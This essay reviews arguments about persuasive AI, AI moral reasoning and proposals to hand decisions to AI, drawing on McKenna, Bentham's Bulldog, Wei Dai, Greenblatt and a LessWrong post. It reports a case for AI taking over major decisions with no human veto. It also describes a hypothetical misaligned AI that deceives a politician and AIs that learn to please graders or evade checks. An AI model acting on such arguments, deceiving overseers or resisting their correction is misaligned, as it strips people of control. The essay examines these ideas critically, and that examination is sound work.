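*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) defends treating human and AI arguments differently, which labels would help readers do. A good argument is good whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and can easily miss subtle mistakes outside their own specialism. Knowing the author helps them decide what to read, which details to take on trust, and how far to let someone else's assumptions influence their own. The article maintains that human experts think better than language models. If AI became better at philosophy than people, the same reasoning would favour reading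 the AI.

### Who supplies the arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries less about AI's skill at persuasion than about its scale and who owns it. McKenna assumes that AI is about as persuasive as people, and considers a favourable case in which companies use it to offer genuine arguments for conclusions they sincerely accept.

On this view, it can be rational to be persuaded by an AI. Rational people respond to reasons, and a reason is just as good when a machine wrote it. Readers often have to trust a source's facts, but McKenna sees no grounds for trusting AI less than people unless it is much less reliable. Like the dilemma's third premise, that reply leaves out how often people believe each source. The omission matters little if AI is only as persuasive as people, as McKenna assumes, but a great deal if Deller's prediction is right.

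McKenna is mainly concerned with what the paper calls the "marketplace of arguments". Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people depend on universities, newspapers and one another for a fair selection. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, and the few companies that can afford to build the leading models could dominate the supply. McKenna compares AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a living and had a reputation for arguing any side.

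Suppose a question has ten good arguments on each side, and a chatbot gives eight from one side and two from the other. Each argument could be honest and factually correct, so a fact-checker would find no errors, but a reader who weighed them all sensibly would still lean too far one way. This harm doesn't require superhuman persuasion, so it could occur even if Deller's prediction is wrong.

McKenna doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people, because people evolved to be wary of untrustworthy sources. AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but mainly by writing more and faster. This supports McKenna's emphasis on quantity. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay about the study, highlights the researchers' warning that the technology could give power to whoever controls it.

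AI could also give people a fairer selection of arguments. McKenna notes that the same chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on the request. Someone whose friends all eat meat can now hear a strong case against it whenever they like. This does little for people who never ask, and it fails if a company has trained its model not to give certain arguments.

Regulating the supply would be difficult, because people who disagree about the truth will also disagree about who is abusing AI. McKenna imagines health officials using a chatbot to promote a new vaccine. People who trust the vaccine would consider this public information, while those who don't would consider it propaganda. A rule that allowed AI to argue only for true conclusions would restart the dispute about the vaccine.

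### The case for letting AI decide

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is much more optimistic. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that AI could become so good at ethics that people should let it make the most important decisions. He thinks it could exceed people in virtue and intelligence, and could keep up with events that move too fast for human politicians.

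Almost every past society committed terrible wrongs that it mostly didn't recognise, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and may one day neglect that of enormous numbers of conscious computer programs. Asking AI for advice might not be enough to prevent such neglect, because people tend to ignore moral advice they don't want to hear. An AI that took over would therefore need to reflect on ethics and change its mind, instead of preserving today's values.

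The essay holds AI to a human baseline, on which handing over "must only beat the alternative". Its author guesses that a world that follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories has less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers towards any moral goal has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. If the best world scores 100, the unguided world scores less than 1. A 2% chance of the best world would then be worth more than a certainty of the unguided one, even if the other 98% led to worlds of no value.

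That makes the bar very low, but only if failure scores no lower than zero. If there is also a 5% chance of a world as bad as the best one is good, the expected score falls from 2 to −3. A sincere mistake could lead to such a world, since a totalist AI might create the trillion lives that critical-level theories count as a disaster. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly reply that people might also cause disasters, for instance by mistreating those conscious programs. So the comparison depends on the chance of disaster under each arrangement, and nobody knows how to measure either.

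An AI that made decisions itself wouldn't have to persuade anyone to follow them. In that respect it would resemble the letter-sorting machine. But people would first have to decide that the AI was fit to take over. Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for this, and they differ in how much they depend on people's opinions of the AI's arguments:

| Condition | Possible evidence | Must people judge its arguments? |
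|---|---|---|
| Alignment: it has no hidden aims | Good behaviour when it could get away with bad behaviour, or direct study of its internal workings | No |
| Intelligence: it is capable enough for the decisions it takes over | Performance on difficult tasks | Not where the tasks have checkable results |
| Testing: it has handled smaller responsibilities | Running a company well, then a period of advising people on major decisions | Not for the company, but often for the advice |
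| Coherence: its preferences are stable | Consistent choices that change only for good reasons | Partly, to decide which reasons are good |
| No lock-in: it remains willing to revise its values | Changes of view in response to new evidence | Partly |
| Philosophical aptitude: it looks for moral truth and reasons well | Philosophers' ratings and philosophy benchmarks | Yes |

A persuasive but unreliable AI could seem to meet the condition of philosophical aptitude more easily than any of the others. Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI with this aptitude to hold some moral views that people don't. This is reasonable because earlier moral advances also seemed strange at first, but a persuasive mistake could as well.

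The essay also argues that people should not keep a veto once AI's judgement is better than theirs, since a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. But Carlsen's wins show that he is the better player. If the beginner had never seen the end of a game, and knew only that Carlsen explained his moves brilliantly, it would be much less clear that the beginner should give up the veto.

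Bentham's Bulldog proposes safeguards. People could keep control of the solar system while AI managed more distant resources, and the leading companies' models might have to agree on a plan before it went ahead. If the handover came early, a legal process could allow people to take power back. That process would protect them only if they noticed something had gone wrong and the AI didn't talk them out of using it.

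### Whether philosophers could mark an AI's work

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a second essay by Bentham's Bulldog, ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. It gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. It also describes ways to check whether an AI's philosophy is any good.

The first is an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could grade AIs, and developers could use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. At each stage, the graders would grade the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

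Such grades would be informative, because a philosopher can spot an invalid step, a word that changes its meaning halfway through, or an obvious objection that the author has ignored. But if three AIs write excellent defences of three incompatible moral theories and all get top marks, at least two of them have defended false conclusions. Marks for reasoning alone can show that an AI argues well, but not that it is right. If graders also rewarded the right conclusion, they would have to use their own opinion of what that was, and the AI would learn to repeat it.

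Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal Kantian might be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian, but expects that enough skill would eventually reveal the truth, much as competence in biology leads people to accept evolution. But biologists also had fossils and experiments. A better argument for the ladder is that people already seem to know some things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Philosophers have also largely abandoned logical positivism, roughly the view that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or verifiable. So argument can produce progress without feedback, at least among philosophers who haven't been trained over thousands of rounds to win one another's approval.

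Such training might make a philosopher's approval a worse guide to the truth, as happened with the judges in the experiments on human approval. Professional philosophers might do better than those judges, especially if they had weeks instead of minutes. Researchers could test this by asking philosophers to grade arguments for right and wrong answers to unfamiliar puzzles in logic and probability, then training an AI on their grades. If arguments for right answers kept earning higher grades as the AI improved, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove the same of ethics, where the disputed premises are of a different kind.

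The later rungs of the ladder depend on AI graders. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models could keep up persuasive debates and change the minds of participants and audiences, but failed to show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. Newer models may do better, but small errors could still compound. If each generation of graders had a 90% chance of choosing a better successor over one that was merely more convincing, the chance of ten right choices in a row would be about 35%. Later graders might correct an earlier mistake, unless the AI chosen for being convincing had the same weakness as the graders that chose it.

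Under Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising, developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another might prefer simpler theories. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and forecasting, so nobody would have to grade their philosophy. They would then put ethical questions to the AIs that did best.

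Testing AIs on physics and forecasting helps, because a persuasive argument can't make a forecast correct. But two AIs might do equally well on these tests and differ only in how far they trust moral intuitions, and that difference could determine their answers about population ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions.

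Both plans could also use agreement between AIs as evidence, though shared mistakes would again weaken it. Shulman's AIs would differ by design, so their agreement should count for more than that of three ordinary chatbots, but they would still learn many of their moral intuitions from human writing. A dozen different AIs trained entirely on the writing of a society that kept slaves might well agree that slavery was acceptable.

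### An AI that means well and is wrong

In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses whether people must solve *metaphilosophy* before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Without an account of these things, philosophers grading an AI would rely on their sense of what good philosophy looks like.

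Dai is also concerned that AI's philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. This is plausible, because a computer can't check moral arguments the way it checks programs. People who saw an AI solve difficult technical problems every day might easily assume that it was equally good at ethics. Dai also worries about "illegible problems", important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. Graders wouldn't penalize an AI for overlooking one, because they would have overlooked it too.

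An AI with good intentions could reach a mistaken moral theory and sincerely persuade people to adopt it, though discussions of super-persuasive AI often imagine a machine with bad intentions. A lie detector would find nothing, because the AI wouldn't be lying. Telling it to use only accurate arguments, which helped in the conspiracy experiments, would do little if the AI believed its false premises.

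One possible remedy is to train AI to be better at being right than at persuading. Developers could penalise a model whenever people approved of its argument for a provably false conclusion. This would discourage persuasive tricks that work regardless of the truth. But developers could apply the penalty only where someone could prove the conclusion false. The model might learn to argue carefully in general, or only on subjects where people can detect its errors.

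Sincere, persuasive and mistaken people have always existed, and some have led whole countries astray, as a defender of the dilemma could reply. But they usually had opponents who could argue about as well as they did. If everyone consulted the same AI and found it more convincing than any human critic, its mistakes would meet much weaker opposition.

### Deferring on work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a more limited handover, in which AIs would do almost all the work of making their successors safe, manage other serious risks, and choose the strategy for doing so. Unlike Bentham's Bulldog, Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values. He thinks developers may have to make this handover in a hurry, which he regards as extremely risky, and he would much prefer more time.

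The AIs must not be secretly working against people, a problem that the essay mostly sets aside. They must also reason well where feedback is poor or absent, and try equally hard whether or not people can check their work. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the judgement of top human experts in AI safety. The AIs don't have to be perfect, because a good enough first generation would improve the judgement and alignment of the next.

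Those experts disagree strongly with one another, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the AI should match. Greenblatt thinks almost any of the thoughtful ones would do, because poor choices might make the work several times slower without making it fail, and experiments could settle many of the disagreements. That is plausible for technical research but less so for population ethics, where choosing the wrong theory does more than delay finding the right one.

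Testing such an AI is difficult because checking a piece of work can take nearly as long as doing it, so reviewing a project that would take people several years could also take years. Greenblatt therefore suggests testing AIs on similar work that people understand better. Developers could keep the results of an established field, such as string theory, out of an AI's training data and see whether it made sensible progress in that field on its own. An AI could also try to reproduce or improve on unpublished work on hard conceptual questions by two research groups, MIRI and CLR.

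Greenblatt accepts that in philosophy people can't get a highly accurate answer just by spending more effort. Training and tests that rely on human judgement might therefore produce an AI that only imitates that judgement, including its mistakes. He hopes to detect this by varying the quality of supervision. For example, developers could train an AI on grades from people who spent ten minutes on each answer, then have other people spend a week grading the same answers. If the grades dropped sharply, the AI would have learned to please hurried graders. If the grades held up at several levels of effort, there would be some reason to expect them to hold up under even better scrutiny.

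This is probably the best test available, and it should work well wherever graders with a week to study the work would find mistakes they would miss in ten minutes. With a moral theory, a week or even ten years of study may leave them just as convinced of the same false premise. The AI's work would then survive careful scrutiny even though its conclusion was wrong.

An AI that imitated expert judgement perfectly would meet the human baseline almost by definition. But Greenblatt imagines thousands of copies or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. Those copies would tend to repeat the same mistakes. He suggests combining several styles of reasoning, which could restore some variety. He also recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because people can supervise them more easily. If more capable AIs are also more persuasive, the mistakes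 of these less capable ones would also be less convincing.

### Whether politicians would discount AI's advice

People who are used to biased advice may be harder to persuade than those who worry about persuasive AI assume. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI, and later believes its false claim that a longtime adviser is disloyal.

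A commenter on the post was sceptical, and expected AI advisers to cause problems of roughly the same size as human experts do. Politicians already take advice from technical experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They sometimes trust these experts too much or too little, but democracies have survived. This is a good objection, because politicians can discount advice without knowing the right answer. A minister who knows that generals always ask for more money can cut the request without being a military expert.

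The post's author replied that an AI would be an assistant as well as an adviser. It would summarise documents and filter the politician's information, so it could influence what they knew about the alternatives. The author thought human advisers had done limited harm partly because politicians did most of the thinking themselves and could talk to people who disagreed. The commenter then accepted that there would be a strong temptation to defer to highly capable AIs on every question of strategy, but thought it would come from the AIs' competence, not their persuasiveness.

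That distinction explains how sensible people could go wrong. The politician has good reason to trust the AI about infrastructure, where its warning proved correct. The mistake is to trust it as much about an adviser's loyalty, which is much harder to check, and it would be a bigger mistake to do so about ethics. The politician also cannot count on learning to correct for the AI's errors, since people in the puzzle experiments did so only when they saw the right answers.

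Suspicion may offer some protection. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. But being more critical of everything an AI writes also means rejecting more of its good arguments. A minister can cut a general's budget request by about the right amount because generals have been asking for money for centuries and their bias is well known. Nobody yet knows the direction of an AI's bias on population ethics, so the minister wouldn't know which way to correct for it.
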